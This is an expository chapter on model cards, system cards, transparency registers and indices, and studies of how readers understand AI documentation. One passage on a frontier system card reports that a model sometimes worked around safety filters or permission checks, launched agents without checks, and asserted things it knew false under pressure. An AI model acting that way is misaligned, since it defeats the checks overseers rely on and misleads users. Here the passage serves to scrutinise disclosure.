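| Section | What the developer writes | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, whom to contact | Version 3, a neural network, built by the lender's own staff |
| Intended use | Main purpose and users, and uses outside its scope | Scores applicants for personal loans; not for mortgages or business loans |
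| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Applicant's group and type of employment |
| Metrics | How the developer measures performance, and any cut-offs | Share of correct predictions at the current cut-off |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing, and the reason for choosing them | 5,000 branch loans from 2019 to 2022 that the model did not train on |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups | 40,000 branch loans from the same years |
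| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for factors in combination | Accuracy by group and employment |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | A wrong refusal may push someone towards a costlier loan |
| Caveats and recommendations | Other limits, and tests still to do | No evidence about applicants whom the lender refused |

Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing excluded uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a note that a model is not suitable for texts shorter than 100 tokens. The most useful exclusions are close to the intended use, because people are more likely to try those uses. For example, a lender's mortgage department might well borrow a credit model built for other kinds of loans.

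Readers can also find gaps by comparing sections. If the lender listed online applications as an intended use, a careful reader would notice that it had tested the model only on branch loans.

Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards so that companies would not have to reveal proprietary training techniques, and accepted that some could not describe their training data at all. They hoped the cards would serve readers ranging from software developers to people affected by a model, who might use a card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that the format may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

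### How one accuracy figure hides a gap

Mitchell and colleagues' main proposal is that developers should report results separately for different groups. Here is how the lender's model did on its 5,000 test loans.

| Correct predictions | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 3,384 of 3,600 (94%) | 616 of 700 (88%) | 4,000 of 4,300 (93%) |
| Self-employed | 540 of 600 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 600 of 700 (86%) |
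| All | 3,924 of 4,200 (93%) | 676 of 800 (84.5%) | 4,600 of 5,000 (92%) |

If the lender published only the model's overall accuracy of 92%, readers could not tell that it was wrong about 40% of self-employed borrowers in group B. Overall accuracy weights each group by its size, and these borrowers are only 2% of the total. If the model had been wrong about all 100 of them, its overall accuracy would still have been 90.8%.

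Separate results for each group and each type of employment would help, but the lowest figure in the "All" row and the "Both groups" column is 84.5%. The 60% appears only when the results are broken down by group and employment type together. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for such combined results with the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976 over discrimination against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so Black women had no chance of either job.

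Results for combinations of groups come from fewer people, so they are less precise. With 100 borrowers, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, which is still far below the model's accuracy for anyone else. With ten borrowers, the lender could have concluded very little, but it would still do better to publish the percentage with the number of people than to leave the row out.

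A useless model can also have high accuracy. If 8% of the 5,000 borrowers defaulted, a program that predicted repayment for everyone would be 92% accurate too. The lender should report separately how many defaults the model missed and how many good borrowers it wrongly flagged, the two kinds of error at issue in the COMPAS dispute.

### From the model to the system

A model card for the credit model would leave out everything else that shapes the lender's decisions. The lender might first use a separate model to screen applications for fraud, then score the rest with the credit model and have staff review the refusals. In this example, 1,000 people apply from each group.

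| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the fraud filter | 50 | 200 |
| Approved by the credit model | 570 of 950 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Refusals that staff reversed | 57 of 380 (15%) | 16 of 320 (5%) |
| Final approvals | 627 (62.7%) | 496 (49.6%) |

The credit model approves 60% of the people it scores in each group, so its card could truthfully report an impact ratio of 1. The ratio for the whole system is 0.79. The fraud filter and the staff cause the entire gap, which a reader could not find in a document about the credit model alone.

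In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) at IBM make a similar point about services that companies sell to one another, since a single service may combine many models trained on many datasets. They based the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states how it tested a product and which standards the product meets. A FactSheet covers a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The supplier fills it in and the customer examines it before buying, but as with a declaration of conformity, the customer relies on the supplier to report accurately.

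Meta applied the idea to ranking, where no single model makes the decision. In June 2023 it published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram. Each card describes how one part of a site, such as the main feed, gathers posts that a person could see, predicts how the person might respond, and combines the predictions to order the posts. The cards also explain which settings a user can change. They are easier to read than most model cards because Meta wrote them for users, but they contain no error rates and do not give the weight of each prediction. For example, a user could learn that Instagram predicts whether she will comment on a post, but not whether a likely comment counts for more than a likely "like".

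### Public registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish overviews of their own systems in a register, because people can't switch to another tax office as easily as to another social network. Citizens can look up a system in the register without knowing which company built it.

The UK's register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. Each record has a short description in plain language and a longer part on who is responsible for the tool, how staff use its output, what data it uses and what the risks are. The information on how staff use the output is valuable because offices can differ in whether they treat the same score as a suggestion or a decision.

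In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to publish records. By January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records, far fewer than the number of such tools one would expect a modern state to have. The missing records are hard to interpret, as are New York's missing hiring audits.

Local Law 35 requires New York City agencies to report the algorithmic tools they have used, and the city publishes a list of them every year. The 2025 list, published in March 2026, had a record number of entries, which could mean that agencies used more tools or that they reported more of them. The State Comptroller found in August 2026 that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*.

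The August report followed up on a 2023 audit of AI governance at agencies including the police and the Department of Education. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative tools, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks. But it relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary. City & State reports that the city also lacked consistent standards and a formal way for the public to raise concerns.

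A register compiled from agencies' own reports is likely to miss the tools that most need attention, because agencies will not report algorithms they have not noticed they are using or would rather not discuss. Laws passed in 2025 require the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By August the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work. Comparing the register with purchasing records would be a better check, because agencies have to pay for most of the tools they obtain from companies.

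### A frontier developer's system card

Developers of frontier AI now publish the longest overviews. OpenAI released a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and one for GPT-4 the following year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a document about the model alone could not fully describe either product. Anyone can use Fable, whose filters block some work in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos directly. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

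The September card covers seven areas, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and capabilities. The evidence comes from automated tests, expert panels, monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic, and outside evaluators. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

The results on suicide and self-harm depend heavily on what the developer tests. Anthropic measured how often the model responded appropriately, first to single messages and then over whole conversations. It ran both tests on the bare model, which other companies use to build their own products, and on its own website, where standing instructions called a system prompt guide the model.

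| Appropriate responses | Bare model | Anthropic's website |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 99.3% | 100% |
| Whole conversations | 60% (± 14 points) | 94% (± 7 points) |

If Anthropic had reported only the results for single messages, readers would have thought the problem was almost solved. The results for conversations matter more to someone in distress, who may talk to a chatbot for an hour. They also matter to a company building a counselling service, which will get the bare model's behaviour unless it follows Anthropic's advice to add its own instructions. The bare model scored 60% on conversations, up from 54% for the previous version, Mythos 5, but both scores have a margin of error of 14 points, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

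Some of the findings are unflattering. The model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it had marked as false. In rare cases during internal use at Anthropic, it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. In even rarer cases, it started other agents without permission checks. Anthropic says all these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That could still mean up to 1,000 cases in 10 million completions, so the rate is hard to judge without knowing how many completions Anthropic monitored.

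The conclusions about catastrophic risk depend heavily on judgement. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a notable result. The company concluded that the model might significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and applied the matching safeguards. A second threshold is whether the model could replace rare experts in developing new weapons. Here the company relied on reviewers' opinions, for instance that the model's plans were over-optimistic and its ideas seldom new. The reviewers sometimes disagreed. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero for usefulness.

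In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a response to the version 5.2 card published on 9 November, Mowshowitz (2026) asks the company to state what result would have crossed the second biological threshold. He agrees that the new model did not cross it, but sees a risk in making each decision by impression. If every model is only slightly better than the last, the company may never find a natural moment to declare the threshold crossed. He disagrees outright with the company's decision on a different threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up research.

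### What the card leaves out and what outsiders could check

Much of the missing information concerns how the company built the model. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the June release of version 5, listed the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed. In September, Anthropic described its training data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also briefly described its filtering and named its crawler. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the November version of this section. The section would be of almost no help to someone who wanted to know why the model did badly in long conversations.

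Anthropic also reports less detail by group than Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. It used a public set of questions that test for stereotypes about age, race, gender, disability and other attributes. On questions that gave enough information to answer, the model was right 89.9% of the time, with a bias score close to zero. But the tables combine all the attributes, so a bias in favour of one group could cancel out a bias against another.

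An outsider could check some of the card's statements much more easily than others.

| Statement | How an outsider could check it | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model scores 98.3% for political even-handedness | Run the test, which Anthropic has published, on Fable 5.1 | Whether Fable's extra filters change some answers, and whether the AI that grades them is reliable |
| The company's crawler follows the instructions that websites publish | Compare a website's visitor logs with its instructions | Whether the site's pages reached the company through someone else's dataset |
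| The website version responds well in 94% of conversations about self-harm | Write and grade similar conversations | Whether a different result comes from the model or from the choice of conversations |
| Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved evading controls | Inspect the company's logs, with its permission | How many cases the monitoring missed |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research | Examine internal measures that the company has redacted | How much of any speed-up comes from AI |

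Anyone can rerun a public test of political balance. The last two statements are more important because they bear on whether the company can control its models and how fast the models are improving, but checking them requires the company's cooperation. METR had that cooperation for its autumn assessment.

### How complete the overviews are

Most developers write far less documentation than Anthropic. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a model card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify the sections in each card.

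| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained a model and left out how well it worked. Even these percentages overstate how complete the sections were, because a section counted as complete if it contained anything relevant. Liang and colleagues found results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all the cards. The results were usually totals for a whole test set, the kind of figure that concealed the lender's gap. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed improper uses. About 85% of the sections on environmental impact matched text that model-building software inserts automatically, so few developers had written their own.

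*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed a smaller, newer sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, and the results look better. More than 90% covered evaluation metrics, and about 60% mentioned uses outside the model's scope. The difference may reflect real progress, but it may also come from the choice of cards or a different way of counting. Only about a fifth of the cards discussed interpretability, meaning how anyone could understand the model's workings.

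Liang and colleagues also tested whether writing a card makes a model more popular. They chose 42 well-used models with no card or one of at most 100 words, and one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for them. Each took about 40 minutes and ran to roughly 600 words. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card. The estimate of the effect is

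(change in models with new cards) − (change in the other models).

If downloads rose by 20% in the first set and by 5% in the second, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes the effects of anything that influenced all the models, such as a holiday. The team found a moderate increase in downloads. This gives developers a self-interested reason to write cards, and 40 minutes is little time to spend. But downloads don't show whether anyone chose a more suitable model or avoided a misuse. The experiment was also short, and one skilled writer wrote all the cards.

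### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Hugging Face cards come mostly from small developers and hobbyists. The Foundation Model Transparency Index instead scores the companies behind foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. A company gets a point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, and each indicator is whether the company has published a particular fact. One original indicator was whether the developer discloses the wages it pays to people who prepare its data.

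| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit reports. Some companies disclosed facts for the first time in these reports, so part of the 21-point rise in the average score came from disclosures that the index prompted.

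Wan, Klyman and colleagues report the fall to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including IBM, OpenAI and Google, submitted reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

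Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had added indicators, made several others harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, so the fall does not mean that the average company withdrew a third of what it used to publish. A company that published exactly the same documents both times would lose 12 points if it satisfied 16 of 20 easy indicators and only four of the 20 harder ones that replaced them. The gap between IBM and xAI is more informative because the researchers scored both on the same indicators. IBM's score shows that a company can satisfy nearly all of them and stay in business, although IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than companies competing for the most capable model.

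The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could earn a point by publishing a terrible test result. It also does not cover the confidential reports that companies increasingly give to governments and partners. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looked at how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release and found uneven progress. It warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments favour confidential disclosure, which may give a regulator better information but does not help a hospital choose a model.

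### When developers describe themselves

The people who write a system overview usually built the system and want others to use it. Outside review can help correct for this, but its value depends on who controls the text. METR (2026) contributed a summary of its tests to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the summary contains nothing METR thinks is false, but they cannot see anything editing removed. For that reason, METR's separate review of Anthropic's risk report was a stronger check.

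Law can also deter developers from misleading readers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarise the assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Officials can enforce this ban, but they would need evidence from inside a company to prove most such statements false.

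Overviews also go out of date, sometimes before they are published. METR wrote its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and the card appeared on 9 November. In between, METR completed a longer assessment of Anthropic based on far more internal information, so it had to refer readers to that assessment for its broader view. Systems may change just as quickly. Shortly before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic revised its website's system prompt to improve how the model handles self-harm. A later revision could raise or lower the 94% figure without any change to the model, and a reader of the September card would not know about the revision.

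Version numbers and dated lists of corrections help with this. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and within two days had corrected labels on several charts and revised its account of one set of safeguards. In April, the company took one day to correct its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which had quoted a statement from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, as Mythos Preview's own. The list of changes lets readers see what was wrong. These corrections fixed errors in the documents, but the lender's harder task is remembering to update its card when someone moves the cut-off.

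Developers also choose what to measure, and they can have good reasons for dropping a test. Anthropic no longer runs some automated tests of AI research skills because recent models beat the best human scores, and it plans to drop a biology test that it considers a poor guide to real danger. But each change makes it harder to compare a model with its predecessors, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a test was dropped because it was no longer useful or because the results were embarrassing.

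Required fields limit what developers can leave out. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) matched the entries of model and data cards to a draft of the EU's AI Act, so that developers would have to describe a model's capabilities and limitations and report its results on standard tests. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) instead introduced DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in missing sections while they build the model and links the text to the relevant code. Prompts work best for facts that developers know but forget to write down. They help less when a developer would rather not publish a result. Even a required field can be filled with stock text, as most of Hugging Face's environmental sections are.

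A stricter rule would set the groups, the measures and the test data before the developer saw any results. If a regulator had required every lender to report missed defaults and wrong refusals by group and employment on the most recent year's loans, the lender could not have used the 92% figure to hide the 60% one. The rule would suit credit scoring because lenders all predict much the same event. It would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, whose users may ask it to do almost anything.

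## What readers learn from these explanations

An accurate overview is of little use if its readers misunderstand it. Researchers test what people learn by showing them a description of a system, then asking them questions or giving them a task. Suppose the lender showed its data description to members of the public. Afterwards they might feel better informed, trust the lender more or less, or change their minds about whether it is fair. They might also get better at predicting which applicants it will refuse. A reader can show any one of these results without the others, though studies often treat them as interchangeable.

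### Four outcomes

| Outcome | A question for the lender's readers | What besides understanding could produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | How well do you understand how the lender decides? | The description is clearly written, but the reader has misread it |
| Trust | Would you rely on the lender's decisions? | The reader is impressed that the lender published anything |
| Judgement of fairness | Is the lender's way of deciding fair? | The reader already liked or disliked automated lending |
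| Predicting or correcting behaviour | Will the lender approve this applicant? Which records should it fix? | Common sense or a lucky guess |

Only the last outcome measures comprehension directly, because its questions have right answers. Trust is especially hard to interpret. If the lender's data are bad, a reader who understands the description should trust the lender less, so a rise in trust would mean the description had misled her.

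Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 studies in which people used explanations of models. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on trust and on tests of understanding, such as forward simulation, in which a person predicts what the model will do with a new input. They did not make people rate systems as fairer. The review covers many kinds of explanation techniques, including individual explanations, so its results may not hold for data descriptions and system overviews.

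### Descriptions of training data for the public

*Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) adapted Gebru and colleagues' datasheet for people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. The adapted version had five headings: how the data were collected, whom the data covered, recommended uses, potential issues and general information. Each heading opened to show short questions and answers.

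Anik and Bunt first interviewed 17 people, 15 of whom were not machine-learning experts. Nine did not know that machine-learning systems could be unfair, and one reasoned that a computer program ought to be fair because computers are accurate. Everyone liked the idea of the data descriptions, and 16 thought the descriptions could affect their trust. Anik and Bunt then removed the questions about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset, because participants understood the answers but did not find them useful. The funding question would probably still be useful to an auditor looking for conflicts of interest.

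In the second study, 27 people read descriptions for four imaginary systems. The descriptions for software that recommends bail decisions and software that recognises facial expressions showed data with obvious flaws, such as small samples and lopsided mixes of gender and race. Those for university admissions and speech recognition showed fairly balanced data. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each description and gave an interview at the end.

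| Median score | Scale | Balanced data | Flawed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6 to 42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4 to 28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Description gave an idea of the data | 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |

The differences in trust, fairness and comfort were statistically significant. Participants felt equally well informed in both conditions, so the clarity of the descriptions does not explain these differences. The same two systems always had the flawed data, so the study cannot separate the effect of the flaws, which are the obvious explanation, from the effect of the systems themselves. Many people might, for example, trust bail software less than speech recognition regardless of its training data.

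Participants' trust did not differ significantly with their expertise in machine learning. Median trust was 28 among beginners, 26.75 among people with a technical background but no experience of machine learning, and 31.5 among experts. With only eight to ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Four of the nine experts thought the descriptions would better suit people with training like their own. None of the other participants shared this concern, and nearly everyone found the descriptions easy to follow. But the study did not test anyone's understanding, so the four experts could still have been right.

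Five of the 27 participants trusted the systems more just because an explanation was provided, which they took as a sign of openness. A company could gain these readers' trust by publishing an explanation even if it described very poor data. For the other 22, trust depended on what the explanation said. One beginner credited the developers with disclosing a 3.7% error rate in the face data but considered the rate unacceptable.

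Eighteen participants found the mix of people in the data most influential. One expert said that an applicant from India would have reason to doubt an admissions model if only 1% of its data came from Indians. That doubt is sensible, although a model does not always have a high error rate for a group that makes up little of its data. Because the systems were imaginary, no one could check whether participants had correctly identified who would receive worse decisions. Six participants said they could not judge fairness from the data alone, and three of them, all experts, wanted to know which factors the system used.

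Anik and Bunt also left out a group without an explanation because they preferred to cover more scenarios and earlier research had found that people respond well to explanations. The medians therefore compare two kinds of description but don't measure the effect of either one. For example, median trust was 31 with the balanced descriptions and 26.5 with the flawed ones, but this difference could arise because the balanced descriptions raised trust or because the flawed ones lowered it.

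A later position paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2023), proposed using such descriptions to study how explanations can do harm, but had no results yet. The project's web page, *Data-Centric Explanations* (University of Manitoba), also lists a 2024 study of the criticisms people make of AI systems after reading about the training data, and of whether the style of presentation matters. Criticisms are a more promising outcome to measure than trust, because researchers can compare them with actual flaws.

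### Descriptions of how a system works

Trust also depends on whether people like their result. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people on an online course who marked one another's essays. A statistical procedure adjusted the marks for graders who were harsh, generous or unreliable. Each learner randomly received one of three messages with the final grade. The shortest described the grade as the one peers gave and did not mention the adjustment. The second explained that the procedure corrected for graders' bias and accuracy. The third added the learner's own marks before and after adjustment.

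Kizilcec then measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6 and compared two groups: learners whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves, and everyone else.

| Average trust | Lower grade than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest message | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Explanation of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Explanation and own marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading less than the others did, except when they received the explanation without their own marks. Kizilcec suggests that the marks either confused them or drew their attention back to the bad grade. Because the marks describe an individual case, the experiment does not show that a longer general description would have had the same effect. The six groups averaged only 17 people each, so the result needs to be replicated.

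The trust score averages four answers: how well learners thought they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers. If a message raised a learner's rating of her own understanding by two points and lowered her trust in her peers by two, her score would not change. Learners rated their own understanding, but Kizilcec could have tested it by asking how the procedure would change a mark of 6 from a grader who usually marked too harshly.

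*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) distinguished more clearly between the effects of explanations. Its online experiment tested several ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed, which selects and orders posts. Every explanation made participants more aware of how the feed works and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct or its behaviour sensible and consistent.

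A user who learns from a general description that a feed ranks posts by predicted interest has a reason to suspect bias, but she would need to see the posts it left out to judge whether the ranking is correct. Readers of Meta's system cards probably face the same difficulty.

### Judging a known unfairness

Judgements of fairness are easier to interpret when researchers know where the unfairness is. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model to predict who would reoffend, using the Broward County records from the COMPAS dispute, and a second version on data they had altered to reduce racial bias. They then changed only each defendant's race and noted whose prediction changed, as an auditor would in a paired test.

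The researchers recruited 160 American crowd workers, who each judged six cases after reading one of four kinds of explanation:

- the weight of each factor in the model, as a row of plus or minus signs;
- the share of people in the training data with each characteristic who had the predicted outcome;
- the changes to this defendant's record that would have reversed the prediction;
- the outcomes of people in the training data with the same or a similar record.

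Weights and shares explain the whole model, while reversals and similar records explain individual predictions. For each case, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

Readers' fairness ratings partly reflected the real unfairness. Readers gave lower ratings to the model trained on unaltered data, and to cases where the prediction would have changed if the person's race had been different. The gap between those cases and the others was larger among people who read individual explanations, although some comparisons between kinds of explanation were only marginally significant.

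The participants who read the weights had a much harder task. The model adds up the weights that apply to a defendant and predicts reoffending if the total is above zero. In the version trained on unaltered data, being Black added 0.177. Race would therefore decide the prediction for a Black defendant whose other characteristics came to −0.1, since the total would be 0.077, but not for one whose other characteristics came to −0.5. Participants saw only plus and minus signs, so they could tell that the model used race but could not do this sum. Those who read about reversals learned directly that a different race would have changed the result, which is partly why individual explanations exposed these cases better.

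Participants' existing views also affected how they responded. About a third considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime, and they did not rate the unaltered model as less fair. They may have understood the model as well as the other participants but disagreed with them about what is fair. People who already trusted machine learning became even more confident in the system's fairness when they read explanations of the whole model. In their interviews, Anik and Bunt also found that people who firmly trusted or distrusted computers were less receptive to the data descriptions.

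### Datasheets and engineers

Engineers who read a datasheet can act on the problems they find, whereas members of the public can only complain about them. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave engineers a problem to solve with an unfamiliar set of training data for face recognition, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one, and relied on it heavily to work out what an issue involved.

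This is stronger evidence than a rating because Boyd had a comparison group and observed people at work. An engineer who says "these photographs may have come from people who never agreed" has learned something relevant, whether or not she trusts the dataset. But she may still train the model without correcting the problem.

Engineers who write datasheets may learn less. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet. The practitioners did not connect the questions with the ethical concerns behind them, and often had trouble putting the needs of future users first. They also wanted to automate as much of the work as possible, which Gebru and colleagues oppose.

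The two findings are compatible because Boyd's engineers had a finished document that they needed for a task, while the 14 practitioners had a list of questions to answer, mostly for other people's benefit. Neither study shows that writing a datasheet makes its author more alert to ethical problems.

### Improving a diabetes model

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could use what they had read to improve a system. They built a website around a model that predicts diabetes. Its training data came from the records of 768 Pima women, members of a Native American people, and had known faults, such as a suspicious number of zeros. Seventy health-care workers, most of them under 30, had 15 minutes to make the model more accurate by changing this data. They could drop variables, exclude patients with extreme values or apply automatic corrections, then retrain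 the model and see its new accuracy.

Each participant received one of three overviews at random. The data-centric overview showed how the values were distributed, summarised likely problems and gave the data a quality score. The model-centric overview ranked the variables by importance and listed approximate rules for the predictions, making it an estimated global logic in Edwards and Veale's terms. The third overview combined the other two.

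| Overview | Participants | Made the model more accurate | Successful share of manual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centric | 25 | 59% | 64% |
| Model-centric | 27 | 40% | 46% |
| Combined | 18 | 89% | 75% |

The first two group sizes may be swapped, because 59% fits 16 people out of 27 and 40% fits 10 out of 25. The combined group was significantly more accurate than the data-centric and model-centric groups, which did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy. The combined group also reported a significantly heavier workload on a standard questionnaire about effort, frustration and similar demands.

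The participants also answered factual questions about how the system worked, and the three groups did about equally well. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how well they thought they understood it. With groups this small, the study was more likely to miss than to detect a difference of less than half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary between people). The experiment gives no evidence that the combined overview improved understanding, although participants who saw it did much better on the task.

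Trial and error could explain this. Participants saw the accuracy after every change and could keep the best version without knowing why it was better. In interviews with 30 other health-care workers, one person who had seen only the model-centric overview said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher."

Some of the improvements may also have been luck, because the website measured every version's accuracy on the same test patients. If someone made three useless changes, each with an independent one-in-five chance of raising the score, there would be a 49% chance that at least one would raise it. Testing on a new set of patients would have shown which improvements were real.

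Dropout may have favoured the combined group, which chance alone would not do. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded the 22 who did not finish the tasks or the questions. If the groups began at roughly equal size, the combined group lost about 13 people and the other two lost about nine in total. Those who persisted with the most demanding overview may have been more able or more determined from the start.

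*Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023), the team's own summary, credits the combined overview with the best results for trust, understanding and accuracy. The statistical tests support only the claim about accuracy. The interviews give better reasons to include information about the data. Sixteen of the 30 people found general information about the model insufficient on its own, often because they already had their own views on which symptoms matter. Eleven also wanted explanations for individual patients, which a general overview cannot provide.

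How long an overview should be may depend on what its readers have to do with it. More information helped the health-care workers in the EXMOS study, who could use it to find faulty records. It appeared to put off the disappointed learners in Kizilcec's study, who could use it only to judge the grade they had received. Kizilcec also measured only the learners' attitudes, which is another reason the two results may not conflict.

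In a follow-up study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 health-care workers a combined overview. Half could edit the training data by hand, and the other half could only choose among automatic corrections. Within ten minutes, 84% of the first group made the model more accurate, compared with 67% of the second. Trust did not change significantly in either group, and people who achieved higher accuracy did not trust the system significantly more.

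This time participants took the test of understanding both before and after the task. Scores rose significantly only in the group that edited by hand, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly from each other, so the result is not good evidence that editing teaches people how a model works. Participants may also have done better because they were answering the questions for a second time. Since everyone saw the overview, the experiment cannot show how much anyone learned from it.

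### How to test comprehension

A better experiment would include people who read nothing about the system and others who read a document of the same length with no useful facts. The second group matters because of readers like the five in Anik and Bunt's study, whose trust rose simply because an explanation existed. The experiment should also present a sound version and a flawed version of every system, so that readers' opinions about bail or lending do not distort the comparison.

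Sound versions are necessary for another reason. Researchers might test two descriptions of the lender's data by asking readers whether the data have a serious flaw.

| Readers who report a serious flaw | Flawed data | Sound data |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 30% | 30% |
| Description X | 70% | 65% |
| Description Y | 70% | 25% |

Description X mostly makes readers suspicious, while readers of description Y can tell good data from bad. The two descriptions would have looked equally good if the researchers had used only flawed data.

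Prediction tests need similar care, because readers can predict many decisions without the explanation. Someone who predicts that the lender will approve everyone will be right 57% of the time. Most readers can do better by using common sense, since anyone can guess that large debts hurt an application. The most informative test cases are therefore those where the model departs from common sense. One example is the model described earlier, which rated self-employed people as low risk because loan officers had accepted only those with large savings. Readers who had understood a good description of that data would predict the mistake, which they couldn't do by intuition alone.

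Such experiments need more people than most of these studies had. If 60% of readers would spot a flaw without a description and 70% with one, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They could use fewer people if each person judged many cases.

Researchers could test readers of a modern system card in a similar way, although a general-purpose model doesn't make just one kind of decision for readers to predict. They could instead ask staff at a counselling service where Fable 5.1 is most likely to fail. Staff who understood Anthropic's card would name whole conversations about self-harm rather than single messages, and would test such conversations before letting clients use the model.

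## What simplifying the model gains and loses

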